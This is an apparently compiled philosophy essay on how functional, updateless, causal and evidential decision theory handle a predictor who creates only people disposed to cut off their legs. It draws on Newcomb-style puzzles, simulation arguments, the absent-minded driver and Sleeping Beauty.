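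### Nobody was there to make the plan

The argument that one should act as one would have bound oneself to act applies to the hitchhiker, but not to the created person, who did not exist beforehand and so could not have bound herself. Schwarz discusses the suggestion, which he attributes to Wolfgang Spohn, that we should all bind ourselves to one-boxing now in case we ever face Newcomb's problem without warning. But even a commitment this general can only be made by someone who already exists, so it would not help her.

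Defenders can answer that FDT never needed an earlier self. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, say explicitly that a prediction can depend on the output of your decision procedure even if someone made it before you were born. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* makes the same point about Bomb that Heighn makes about the creation case: the predictor's model of the agent's procedure made the choice before he fixed what was in the boxes. If so, the created person had an earlier occasion to choose even though she had no earlier self. (That depends on whether a run of the model counts as her choosing.)

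Levinstein and Soares are right that dependence of this kind has no fixed direction in time. This shows that the figures 5.94 and 0.10 are meaningful, which omnizoid had no need to deny, but it does not explain why the created person should be guided by them. The hitchhiker's policy had an expected value for her while she was lying in the desert. But 5.94 was never anyone's expectation, because the created person did not exist before the predictor acted, and once she could expect anything, her prospects were 6 or 10. A defender can reply that 5.94 measures how good it is for her procedure to have a certain output, whether or not anyone was waiting for the result. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the appeal to what the agent would have wanted beforehand, which is what makes the hitchhiker case so persuasive.

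### Whose probabilities, and from when

Which policy is best depends on the probabilities used to evaluate it. CDT and EDT agents use their current probabilities. A UDT agent needs probabilities from before she observed anything, but the created person never had any such probabilities, because she has known that she exists for as long as she has known anything. She has to construct them by starting with her present beliefs and removing some of what she has learned.

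She does not need to know how likely it was that the predictor would ever consider her. If that probability was b, both policies are worth b times as much as before, so the comparison is unchanged. How much of her knowledge she sets aside is a more serious problem. The figure of 5.94 assumes she has forgotten that she exists but still knows that there is a predictor and that he creates people who would cut. But she also learned about him by observation, and later than she learned of her own existence.

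It makes a difference if she forgets him too. Schwarz has a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. He thinks it no more far-fetched than the original, and concludes that without more information about the world we can't say which disposition does better. The creation case can have a counterpart like this. Imagine a second predictor, also right 99% of the time, who creates only people who would keep their legs if the first predictor had made them. The people he creates never face the choice, and live with their legs. Suppose that, by her reconstructed probabilities, each predictor is equally likely to be the one in charge:

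| Policy | If the first predictor is in charge | If the second is in charge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | 5.94 | 0.10 | 3.02 |
| Keep | 0.10 | 9.90 | 5.00 |

Now keeping is the better policy, even though she knows that the first predictor made her. Cutting is better only if the first predictor's prior probability is more than about 63%. Yudkowsky and Soares might call the second predictor unfair, because he rewards people for what they would do in a different problem. But a prior covers everything that might be the case, including unfair predictors.

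She could avoid this by updating on every fact that does not depend on her decision procedure. Which predictor there is doesn't depend on it, so she can treat that as known. Whether he created her does depend on it, so she doesn't update on that. This rule restores 5.94 and 0.10. But the fall of a coin doesn't depend on her procedure either, so she would update on tails and refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. A defender of cutting can therefore have a principled limit on what to forget, but would have to give up a result that supporters of UDT regard as one of its main attractions.

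### Supposing that a function gives a different answer

The FDT agent also has to ask what would have happened if her procedure had returned "keep". If the procedure is a mathematical function that in fact returns "cut", its returning "keep" is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 having a different sum. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason with counterpossibles, and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formula avoids the problem by taking the graph G as given, but someone still has to draw the arrows from the function's output to everything that depends on it, and there is no general method for working out where they go.

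Schwarz doubts that there is any good way to draw them. He points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that mathematicians suppose a falsehood to derive a contradiction from it, and anything follows from a contradiction. If the FDT agent reasoned like that, she could conclude that if her procedure returned "keep" the predictor would not have created her, and also that he would have. Schwarz also doubts that her probabilities would stay coherent, since she would have to keep believing elementary arithmetic along with something that arithmetic rules out. Finally, he asks what else she should change, since it isn't clear whether her procedure's answers to other problems should stay the same if it gave a different answer to this one.

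Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks most people can avoid the difficulty, because it arises only if "my decision procedure" names one particular function. If the phrase means "whichever procedure I use", then supposing that it returns "keep" only means supposing that one uses a different procedure, which is possible. This is the natural reading for humans, because they rarely know what function they compute. An agent that can inspect its own source code may still need real counterpossibles. For such agents, Kocurek, who favours CDT, surveys existing theories and argues that probabilities can remain coherent under impossible suppositions. He thinks the problem is solvable but leaves open which solution is best.

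This removes much of the technical worry in the creation case. The predictor examines whatever procedure a possible person would have, so a different procedure would have meant a different forecast, and the arrows are easy to draw. But the possible reading raises another difficulty when existence is at stake. In the Prometheus story, an embryo blueprint with a different decision procedure might have produced somebody else. In that case, "if my procedure had returned 'keep', I would never have existed" may describe another possible person's prospects.

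Schwarz also objects that an FDT agent sometimes evaluates an act by looking only at situations in which nobody performs it, and this objection fully applies here. With a perfect predictor, FDT gives keeping one's legs the value 0 because the agent then never exists, and so doesn't keep her legs. Yet in ordinary English it is trivially true that if she kept her legs, she would keep them. Schwarz recommends that supporters of FDT speak only of what would happen if the procedure had a different output, not of what would happen if the agent acted differently. They can do this without changing any of their numbers. The 0.10 is then the value of having a procedure that returns "keep", and it is so low because 99 times in 100 the agent never exists.

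## Whether a predictor's simulation of a decision is itself a decision

When critics object that the created person had no earlier occasion to choose, Heighn answers that she had one in the predictor's head. omnizoid denies this: "you only make decisions after you exist." They may be talking past each other, because the claim that her decision also took place in the predictor's head can mean three different things:

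- The predictor and the created person compute the same function, so its output settles both his forecast and her act.
- The predictor's simulation of her is so lifelike that she cannot tell whether she is the simulated person or the created one.
- She may not exist at all, even as a simulation, and may be a merely hypothetical person whom the predictor is reasoning about.

We can call these the same-function claim, the simulation claim and the hypothetical-self claim. Defenders of FDT sometimes switch between them within a single comment. But each requires something different of the predictor, and an objection that refutes one may not affect another.

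### One function, computed twice

Heighn's argument officially rests on the same-function claim, and so on subjunctive dependence. This idea requires distinguishing a function from the things that compute it. Addition has no location or date, unlike the two physical calculators that show 7,336. It doesn't matter which calculator shows the number first, because the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on the function, in Yudkowsky and Soares's terms.

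They count ordinary causal dependence as a special case. If the calculator in Paris showed something else, a scribe copying its display would write something else. Mere correlation does not qualify. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the one in Paris with a green one would leave the one in Tokyo pink. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, which covers the family of theories FDT belongs to, describes Newcomblike problems more loosely, as those in which your decision can correlate with outside events without physically causing them. That description fits even the smoking lesion.

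In the creation case, the function takes a description of the person's situation as its input and returns "cut" or "keep". The predictor computes it while he is considering whether to create her. Years later her brain computes it again for the same input, and she does what it returns. Her later computation does not reach back and alter his forecast. Both come out as they do because of what the function returns. (He is right only 99 times in 100, so the two must sometimes come apart. The easiest way to picture this is that he usually copies her procedure correctly and occasionally makes a slip.)

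On this reading, omnizoid and Heighn can both be right. She makes up her mind only after she exists, as omnizoid says. Heighn uses "decision" to mean the output of the function, which has no date. She could refuse to call the predictor's computation a decision and still grant that his forecast and her act have a common source. The same-function claim does not settle whether that common source should guide her now that she exists.

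The same-function claim requires the predictor to reproduce only the reasoning that settles this one question, not the rest of the agent's mind. Suppose she always picks whatever is best given everything she knows. He can work out on paper that 10 is more than 6, forecast "keep", and not create her. Nobody would suppose that a calculation on paper is conscious, so objections about whether simulations are conscious don't affect the same-function claim.

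### When are two functions the same?

A more serious objection is that there may be no fact about whether the predictor computes her function or only something like it. Bentham's Bulldog points out that even a highly reliable predictor presumably won't run exactly her algorithm, and asks whether his would return something different if hers did. Bentham's Bulldog asks the same about a brother and an almost exact copy, sees no way to answer, and concludes that FDT gives no advice unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

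Exact matches also raise a problem, which the essay takes from MacAskill. He imagines a foreign calculator identical to ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It computes the negative of the sum if the sign means what it means to us, but the same sum in another notation if people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers. The machinery is the same either way, so MacAskill concludes that no objective fact determines which algorithm the calculator runs. He adds that some process in the US economy might happen to share the structure of FDT's algorithm. An FDT agent who imagined her algorithm returning something else would then have to imagine a different economy as well.

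A commenter on the essay replied that the philosopher David Chalmers has a workable test for whether a physical system implements a given computation. Roughly, the system's parts must correspond to the parts of the computation and must be disposed to change as it prescribes, including in states that never occur. The commenter argued that, by this test, the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. The test should also exclude most accidental matches, such as the one with the economy. It helps less with near-copies, because it can show that two algorithms differ but not whether one would have changed along with the other.

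Most of this difficulty goes away in the creation case if we stipulate that the predictor runs a copy of the agent's procedure. But the same-function claim then supports cutting only where that stipulation holds, and it is unclear what to do about a predictor who works from a rough likeness. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this alone counts against FDT, and argues in another version of the essay that if two methods always give the same forecast, it can't matter which one the predictor used.

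Bentham's Bulldog also has a puzzle about a person who is psychologically identical to you until a choice and then chooses in a certain way. Whether the two of you were running the same algorithm seems to depend on what you now do. The created person is in a similar position. She knows that the predictor's model returned "cut", because otherwise she wouldn't exist. If she keeps her legs, her choice differs from the model's output on the same problem, so she and the model weren't computing the same function. The argument for cutting then never applied to her, so she seems able to escape it by disregarding it.

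A defender can answer that which function the model computes depends on how the predictor built it, not on what she does afterward. If he copied her faithfully, she will cut off her legs, so if she keeps them, he made one of his rare mistakes. This seems correct, but it won't persuade someone who is happy to be the result of a mistake. The defender has to add that most people with her attitude never exist, which is the consideration omnizoid thinks she can ignore.

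### Wondering whether one is the simulation

The simulation claim could give her a reason to care. Suppose the predictor forecasts by simulating a possible person in such detail that the simulated person has experiences. The simulated person seems to remember a life, looks down at her legs and considers what to do. The created person later has the same thoughts. Someone having these thoughts has self-locating uncertainty, meaning that she does not know which of several possible subjects she is. If she is the simulated one, answering "cut" will lead the predictor to create a person by ordinary causation, so she is not too late to affect whether that happens.

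This argument needs no new decision theory. One commenter made the point about blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, a discussion of Schwarz's article in LessWrong's open thread for January 2019. Suppose an agent can't tell whether she is a flesh-and-blood victim or a simulation in a potential blackmailer's head, and she cares about the flesh-and-blood person in either case. Even if she follows CDT, she may refuse to pay, since there is some chance that her refusal will prevent the threat. The commenter meant this as a defence of CDT. By the same reasoning, a CDT agent in the creation case may cut off her legs, depending on how likely she thinks she is to be the simulation. So people who will never accept FDT could still accept the simulation claim, but only where the predictor's method produces a second subject who is also unsure whether she is the simulation.

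The computer scientist Aaronson argues in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that any sufficiently good predictor must simulate the person it predicts. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, and says that a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. He imagines facing Newcomb's boxes and choosing by counting the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", which come from his memories of a summer camp. The total is 27, an odd number, so he takes one box. Anyone able to foresee this choice would have to foresee the memories behind it, and could foresee everything else about him too. He can't prove that he is the real Aaronson by pinching himself, because the simulated one does the same. Aaronson concludes that he should take one box, and that he can do so without believing that the future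 affects the past.

Aaronson's readers soon objected that the predictor needs to know only which box you will choose, and that a small part of your brain might be enough to predict that. Aaronson replied that you could base the choice on any memory or feeling you liked. Another reader doubted this, since people have limited powers of computation and can't make a choice depend on just anything. The best objection, from the reader who had raised the point about the brain, was that if Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor would only have to check whether you knew and accepted it.

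The same goes for the creation case. A person who agrees with Heighn will cut off her legs, and one who agrees with omnizoid will keep them. Someone who knew their opinions could probably predict both choices with 99% accuracy without simulating either person. Detailed simulation is necessary only for people who decide the way they would choose between candy bars, and few people would decide whether to lose their legs that way. The commenter in the LessWrong thread describes an even simpler method, in which a predictor sees that someone looks nervous and infers that he would give in to blackmail. This inference doesn't create a conscious being. The simulation claim is therefore true of only some accurate predictors, and Heighn doesn't specify which kind the creation case involves.

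### "The simulation isn't conscious, and I am"

Bentham's Bulldog has heard the simulation claim from many defenders of FDT and finds it bizarre, partly because we can stipulate that the simulated algorithm is not conscious. Since I am conscious, I would then know that I'm not the simulated algorithm.

The usual reply is that a simulation that differs noticeably from me will predict me badly. Suppose that simulated people saw a purple sky. Someone could then resolve to cut off her legs if the sky is purple and keep them if it is blue. Her simulation would cut off its legs, so the predictor would create her, and she would keep her legs and get the full 10. The predictor would be wrong about everyone who thought of this. A predictor with a good record must therefore either hide such differences or deal only with people who don't act on them.

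The same reasoning applies to consciousness. If the model's lack of experience affected its output, the model would be a poor one. If it has no effect, the model will also produce the words "I am conscious, so I must be the created one" and go on to choose "keep". Aaronson's remark about pinching has the same basis.

But this does not answer Bentham's Bulldog. A parrot can learn to say "I am not a parrot", but that gives a person who says the same thing no reason to wonder whether she is a parrot. By stipulation, the created person has experiences and the model has none, so her experiences are excellent evidence about which of them she is, even though the model's words match hers. The reply does show that if she reasons from her own consciousness to keeping her legs, an accurate model will also return "keep". But this only restates the same-function claim, which doesn't require her to doubt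 who she is.

Someone might instead reject the stipulation. On Aaronson's definition, a perfect simulation of a conscious person could hardly fail to be conscious, so stipulating that it isn't would be like stipulating a perfect simulation of multiplication that doesn't multiply. This view about minds is respectable but contested, and it applies only to predictors who simulate whole people. The stipulation is coherent for the predictor with the envelope, and that one case is enough to show that the simulation claim cannot be what supports cutting in general.

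### What a simulation would want

Bentham's Bulldog has a further objection, which applies even if the simulation is conscious and the created person can't tell which of the two she is. Decision theory generally assumes that agents are self-interested, so if I am the simulation, I care what happens to the simulation, not to the real person.

In the creation case, a selfish simulation has a reason to refuse to cut off her simulated legs, because doing so presumably hurts and the person who comes into existence as a result will be somebody else. A selfish agent who doesn't know whether she is the simulation or the created person should therefore keep her legs, which spares her the pain if she is the simulation and gains her 4 if she is the created person. So the simulation claim needs a second premise, that both the simulation and the created person care how things go for the created person.

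Its defenders usually state this premise, though often in passing. When a reader suggested that a simulated world might have different rules, Aaronson answered that your goal, by assumption, is still to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world. One of omnizoid's commenters likewise assumes that you "value existence in the real world". Expected utility theory allows this. Bentham's Bulldog's own introduction to the subject describes utility as a measure of whatever you are optimising for, and people commonly optimise for things beyond their own experiences, as when they write wills or save for their children's education. Someone who learned that she was a short-lived copy of a person with a long life ahead might well care more about that person's life than about her own next few minutes.

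The premise is harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem, however. There the real person exists whatever the simulation does, and one-boxing makes him richer. Here, if the simulation answers "keep", there will most likely be no created person for her to have let down. If she answers "cut", there will be one, who will lose her legs. To prefer "cut", the simulation must regard it as worth something that this person exists, and worth more than her own pain. The creation case ranks the outcomes only for the person herself. (What never existing costs, and whom, is a question in its own right.)

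None of this affects the same-function claim. The predictor's envelope has no goals. An FDT agent who knows that she is the created person judges the possible outputs by her own preferences. The model has to return the same answer as she does, but it doesn't have to share those preferences.

### dxu's hypothetical self

In the LessWrong thread, a user called dxu made a more radical argument in reply to Schwarz's remark that not being blackmailed isn't on the table for the blackmail victim. dxu thought the remark relied on an unstated assumption that how you got into a situation is irrelevant because you are already in it. dxu called this assumption "extremely persuasive, extremely obvious, and extremely wrong."

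The argument starts with an example showing that outcomes can depend on events that never happen. Omega predicts the result of a chess game between you and Kasparov, and gives you $500 if he predicts that you would win. The game never takes place, but whether you get the $500 depends on how it would have gone.

dxu next tells the story from the other side. You are going about your day when you suddenly find yourself in a white void, facing Kasparov across a chessboard. This is the hypothetical player, who doesn't know that he is hypothetical. According to dxu, one could tell every puzzle of this kind from such a person's point of view. When Schwarz says that you are being blackmailed, he assumes that "you" are the real you, but the story never specifies this. What determines it is your decision. If you pay, you are almost certainly real. If you refuse, you are very likely a counterfactual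 version of yourself, and the real you never receives the threat. dxu then asks which of the two you want to be, and thinks the answer is obvious.

The same argument applies to the creation case. A person who cuts off her legs is almost certainly real, while one who keeps them is very likely someone whom the predictor considered but did not create. In the blackmail story, being hypothetical is good news because the real you is better off. In the creation case, it would mean that there is no real you, so by dxu's reasoning you should cut off your legs to be real.

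The commenter who had defended CDT first took dxu to be making the simulation claim, but then realized this was wrong. dxu says that if Omega used some method other than simulation, the hypothetical you would have no perspective, though one can still write from that perspective, as novelists do. The hypothetical-self claim therefore assumes little about the predictor beyond his forecast tracking what you would do. If it were correct, it would support cutting even when the predictor used an envelope. But accepting it means doubting whether you exist. The commenter found this "sketchy" and cited Descartes's "Cogito, ergo sum" ("I think, therefore I am"). You can be unsure what your mind is running on, but it seems you can't doubt that you exist.

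dxu's comment is the defence of FDT that Schwarz answered in 2020. In that reply Schwarz also wrote that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but he didn't agree that it was relevant to rational choice.

Nobody can think "I exist" and be mistaken, so it is no objection that a hypothetical Schwarz would say the same. If he said it, he would exist and be right. Take the 1,000 possible people who would keep their legs, of whom the predictor wrongly creates ten. By dxu's reasoning, each of the ten should think that she is very likely hypothetical, and all ten would be wrong. The other 990 never exist, so none of them ever thinks it correctly. If the predictor's simulations had experiences, most of those who thought "I am probably not the created one" would be correct, but they would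 be simulated and not merely hypothetical. The claim that one may be hypothetical seems plausible mostly because it is easily confused with the claim that one may be simulated.

Other people in the thread tried to repair dxu's argument. One thought that you are certainly the person being blackmailed, and that your decision determines whether that person ever exists, not which person you are. This is tidier, but it still leaves you uncertain whether you exist. Another accepted that "you" in a story normally means a real person, and proposed setting aside the information that you are being blackmailed. You then compare being someone who pays and gets blackmailed with being someone who doesn't pay and is left alone. On this view the past and your decision are both fixed. Your decision doesn't change the past, but when you imagine deciding differently, you also imagine a different past. This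 version makes sense, but it no longer involves a hypothetical self. It is the updateless reasoning of UDT, so anyone who refuses to set aside what she knows will reject it.

### If she could prove that she is not the simulation

Suppose the created person has decisive evidence that she isn't a simulation. A signed statement from the predictor would not be enough, since he could show a simulated person the same statement. But she might know enough about his methods to be sure that his model has no experiences.

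The simulation claim then gives her no reason to cut. She knows that she is the created person, and a CDT or EDT agent in her position keeps her legs. The commenter who mentioned valuing existence in the real world thought that the dispute between omnizoid and Heighn depended largely on whether you can be certain that you aren't in the predictor's simulation. If you can, omnizoid's argument works; otherwise it fails. This describes the simulation claim fairly, but Heighn's argument doesn't depend on that claim.

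Nothing the created person sees counts for or against the hypothetical-self claim, because the predictor can consider a person who sees the same thing. But she can rule the claim out by noticing that she is thinking. All that remains of it is its starting point, that a forecast can depend on what she would do in a situation that never occurs, and the same-function claim already includes that.

Whether the same-function claim holds depends on what the predictor worked out. A decision procedure returns an output for each input, and being certain that she is not simulated is a different input for the agent from being unsure. If he worked out only what she would do when unsure, her best policy is to cut off her legs when unsure and keep them when certain. The procedure can consistently return "cut" in his simulation and "keep" in her actual decision, so even an FDT agent keeps her legs if she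 is certain.

But the predictor would then be wrong about her, and in the creation case he is supposed to forecast what people will do once they exist. If she will be certain by then that she isn't simulated, he has to work out what she would do when certain. He can do that without deceiving any simulated person, just as you can work out what a friend would do with a lottery prize without persuading her that she has won. The agent's creation still depends on her procedure's output. An FDT agent cuts off her legs knowing that she is the created person, and a defender of FDT still has to tell omnizoid why she should cut them off.

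## A model with one simulated and one real decision

An FDT agent cuts off her legs even when she knows that the predictor has already created her. A CDT agent might do the same if she can't tell whether he has created her yet. A simple model shows when she would. The predictor first simulates the agent once. If the simulated agent cuts off her legs, he creates a real agent with the same decision procedure, who then faces the same choice. If the simulated agent keeps her legs, he creates nobody.

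We also have to assume the two runs feel exactly alike, so neither agent can tell which one she is. If the agent leaves her choice to chance, she tosses a fresh coin in each run. Both agents care only about what happens to the created agent.

Suppose the agent cuts with probability p whenever she faces the choice. The created agent exists only if the simulated one cuts, which has probability p. She then cuts with probability p and gets C, or keeps her legs and gets L. The expected value of the policy is:

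- p × [pC + (1 − p)L]

With the main numbers this is 10p − 4p², which rises all the way to p = 1, so always cutting is best and is worth 6. But if L = 4 and C = 1, the formula becomes 4p − 3p². Always cutting is then worth 1, while cutting two times in three is worth 4/3, the highest value any policy reaches. The best outcome needs the simulated agent to cut and the created agent to keep her legs, and two agents who follow the same policy can only differ by luck. Relying on luck pays when life without legs is worth less than half as much as life with them. (The best p is L/(2(L − C)) if C is below L/2, and 1 otherwise.)

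### The absent-minded driver

The second set of numbers comes from a puzzle in game theory. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he has to take the second exit off the highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, and if he passes both he has to spend the night in a motel. He is absent-minded, so when he reaches an exit he can't tell whether it is the first or the second.

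Piccione and Rubinstein had no predictor in mind, and the comparison with the creation case is not theirs, but the two problems have the same structure:

| The driver | The creation case | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exits at the first intersection | The simulated agent keeps her legs, so the predictor creates nobody | 0 |
| Continues, then exits at the second | The simulated agent cuts and the created agent keeps her legs | 4 |
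| Continues at both | Both agents cut | 1 |

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1, so in the bar he plans to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, since his plan takes him through both. Exiting now seems to be worth half of 4, or 2, which is better than the 1 he gets by continuing. He wants to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he has learned only what he expected to learn. If he then reflects that he would also have exited at the first intersection, he concludes that he must be at the first one, where he should continue, and the same reasoning starts again.

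If he can toss coins, his best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3, but the conflict remains. Under that plan he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three, so at an intersection he should be 3/5 confident that it is the first. If he may then pick a new probability of continuing, which will apply there and at any later intersection, his best choice is 1/3. The only plan he would never want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth only about 1.19 as judged from the bar.

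The conflict goes away if he can choose only what to do where he is, and expects to follow the old plan at the other intersection. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues from the first intersection, he can expect 2 on average, and if he continues from the second he gets 1, so continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5 as well. He has no reason to abandon his plan. (He has no positive reason to toss the coin either, since simply exiting would be just as good.)

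Most commentators accepted some version of this answer. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no paradox, because the driver can determine his action only at his current intersection. Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, recasts the driver as two separate agents. But in their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein saw no justification for ruling out in advance a driver who also changes his plan for later intersections.

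Their doubt has less force in the creation case. A driver who makes a resolution at the first intersection might still act on it at the second, even if he has forgotten making it. The created agent inherits nothing from the simulated one except the procedure they both started with, so a resolution the simulated agent makes on the spot ends with the simulation. In causal terms, each agent controls only one choice.

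### A causal reasoner who might be the simulation

A CDT agent in this model considers what her act will cause, which depends on whether she is the simulated agent or the created one. If she is simulated, cutting causes the predictor to create someone. If she is created, the only effect of cutting is that she loses her legs. In either case, she expects the other agent to follow the usual policy.

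Suppose everyone with her procedure always cuts. Both runs then certainly take place, so she is equally likely to be the simulated agent or the real one. If she cuts, the result is C whichever agent she is. If she keeps her legs, the result is 0 if she is simulated and L if she is real, which averages L/2. A policy is stable if a causal reasoner who expects everyone to follow it has no reason to depart from it. Always cutting is therefore stable only if C is at least L/2. With the main numbers, cutting gives 6 and keeping her legs gives an average of 5, so she cuts. With L = 4 and C = 1, cutting gives 1 and keeping her legs gives an average of 2, so she would keep them, and the only stable policy is the driver's mixture.

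With the main numbers, no other policy is stable. If everyone always kept their legs, she would know she was the simulation, and by cutting she would cause the predictor to create someone who keeps her legs, which is worth 10. In general, cutting is better than keeping by (10 − 8p)/(1 + p), which is positive for every p from 0 to 1.

So a person can hold fixed everything she knows, count only the causal effects of her act, and still cut off her legs. She rejects only the first of omnizoid's premises, that people make decisions only after the predictor has created them. If the created agent would always cut, a causal reasoner need only think it 40% likely that she is the simulation to cut as well.

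The predictor in this model never misjudges anyone who always makes the same choice. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, model a fallible predictor in Newcomb's problem, who tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the box at random, and so is right 75% of the time. The same method makes the predictor in the creation case right 99% of the time if he simulates the agent with probability 0.98 and otherwise tosses a fair coin to decide whether to create her. Always cutting is then worth 5.94 and always keeping 0.10, the same as in the policy calculation without simulations. A causal reasoner who expects everyone to cut is 49.7% confident that she is the simulation. Keeping her legs is therefore worth about 5.03 to her, which is still less than the 6 she expects from cutting.

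The result would change if the predictor were much less accurate. If he is right between about 58% and 75% of the time, an agent with the main numbers does best to cut only some of the time. Below about 58%, she does best never to cut. The earlier threshold of 62.5% came from comparing always cutting with always keeping, without considering mixtures of the two.

### Thirders and halvers

The weights of 3/5 and 2/5 depend on a disputed rule about self-locating uncertainty. The usual test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, and on tails they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first time. When she wakes, she is asked how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Thirders answer 1/3, because a third of the expected wakings follow heads. Halvers answer 1/2, because she was certain to wake either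 way and so has learned nothing about the coin.

Generalised thirding, also known as the self-indication assumption, makes the probability of being in a situation proportional to the expected number of times it occurs. In the two-run model, the simulated choice occurs once and the created agent's choice occurs p times on average, so the agent has probability 1/(1 + p) of being simulated and p/(1 + p) of being the created agent. Generalised double halving gives each complete course of events its ordinary probability, then divides that probability equally among the runs it contains. At p = 2/3, there is a 1/3 chance that only the simulation takes place and a 2/3 chance that both runs do, so on this rule the agent should be 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 confident that she is simulated.

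When L = 4 and C = 1, a causal reasoner who uses halving will not stay with the best policy, p = 2/3. Under that policy she values cutting at 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 and keeping at 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, so she wants to cut more often. Her stable policy is to cut about 74% of the time, which is worth 1.32, slightly less than the best policy's 1.33.

She can lose more by betting. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet offered at every waking which, in terms of Beauty's coin, pays $1.10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. A halver accepts each time, so she loses $2 on tails and 45 cents on average. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, generalises the point to all games in which the payoffs from separate wakings add up. In such games a causal thirder always gets the highest expected total, and a halver sometimes does not. The creation case is not such a game, because the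 value of one run's choice depends on the other run's choice.

Halving works better with EDT. An evidential reasoner treats her choice as evidence that the other agent chooses the same way, so she compares whole policies. Halving makes her count each course of events only once, so she arrives at the original formula, p[pC + (1 − p)L], and picks the best policy. With the main numbers, the choice of rule makes no difference, because both rules give even odds when everyone always cuts.

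### Why the best policy is stable

The causal thirder's stable policy is also the best policy, because her gain from cutting rather than keeping, multiplied by 1 + p, equals the rate at which the policy's value rises as p increases. Both are L − 2p(L − C). Raising p slightly makes each run slightly more likely to cut, and for a small enough change the two effects on value add together. The causal thirder adds the same two effects, weighting each agent she might be by how often that agent exists. So if she could gain by departing from a policy, a small change in the policy would improve it, and it would not be the best one.

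Piccione and Rubinstein proved this for every decision problem with imperfect recall, where the agent forgets something she once knew. Jessica Taylor (2016) applies the result to UDT in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (SIA is the self-indication assumption). The agent in Taylor's setting passes through a series of situations, remembers nothing, and acts only on what she currently observes. Taylor notes that the setting covers the driver, both versions of Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, as long as the predictor works by running a copy of the agent. In all of these, any policy UDT recommends is stable for a causal thirder. A CDT agent who thinks she may be simulated can therefore pay the mugger or leave the visible thousand dollars without giving up CDT.

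Every policy that is best in advance is stable for an evidential halver, and every policy that is stable for an evidential halver is stable for a causal thirder, but neither implication holds in reverse. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed this in 2022, and Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) restate and use the result in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*.

A small change to the predictor's method shows the gap in the creation case. Suppose he runs three independent simulations and creates the agent if at least two of them cut. Always cutting is now unstable even with the main numbers. If everyone cuts, three of the four decisions are simulated and none of them can change the vote by itself, so keeping is worth 3/4 × 6 + 1/4 × 10 = 7. The best policy, cutting about 89% of the time, is stable and worth about 6.22. Always keeping is also stable, though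 it is worth 0. If everyone keeps their legs, a simulated agent who cuts is outvoted two to one and gains nothing.

A driver in a bar could compare the two stable policies and choose the better one. According to Aumann, Hart and Perry, whom Piccione and Rubinstein quote in their reply, the driver can coordinate with himself only at this planning stage. The created agent never had a planning stage, and if she expects agents like her to keep their legs, her causal reasoning gives her no reason to switch to the better policy. UDT avoids this problem by comparing policies directly. The theorem therefore shows that a causal reasoner can follow UDT's advice, but not always that she will. With only one simulation, the problem does not arise because there is only one stable policy.

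Tewolde and colleagues also give a practical reason to study such problems. Someone may simulate an AI agent to check that another copy of it will behave in a trustworthy way in the real world, and the real copy will not have access to what the simulated one knew. The predictor in the creation case does much the same, with creation as the reward for passing the test.

### Predictors who do not run a copy

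All these theorems assume that the predictor runs exact copies. Cooper and colleagues ask how far they can relax this assumption and still have a causal reasoner accept the best policy. Their most general method needs no simulations. The agent assigns a probability to being each part of the world that depends on her policy, based on how sensitive that part is to changes in the policy. The method works whenever the dependence is smooth. It does not cover a predictor who creates only agents who are certain to cut off their legs, because his forecast jumps at p = 1.

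If the predictor's chance of creating her is 0.98p + 0.01, his sensitivity to her policy is 0.98 however he makes the forecast. An agent who always cuts then gives the same probability as before, 49.7%, to being the predictor's calculation, even if he does it on paper. This is hard to accept, because a conscious person would have to give nearly even odds to being a calculation on paper. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does, which would justify the figure. Someone who thinks her own experiences show that she isn't a calculation on paper will reject that suggestion, and will then have no causal reason to cut.

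### If the runs share their coin tosses

Suppose the predictor copies even the agent's coin tosses, or the agent cannot randomise. The agent then always makes the same choice in both runs, so the policy is worth pC. Always cutting is best for any C above 0. With L = 4 and C = 1, a UDT agent cuts and gets 1.

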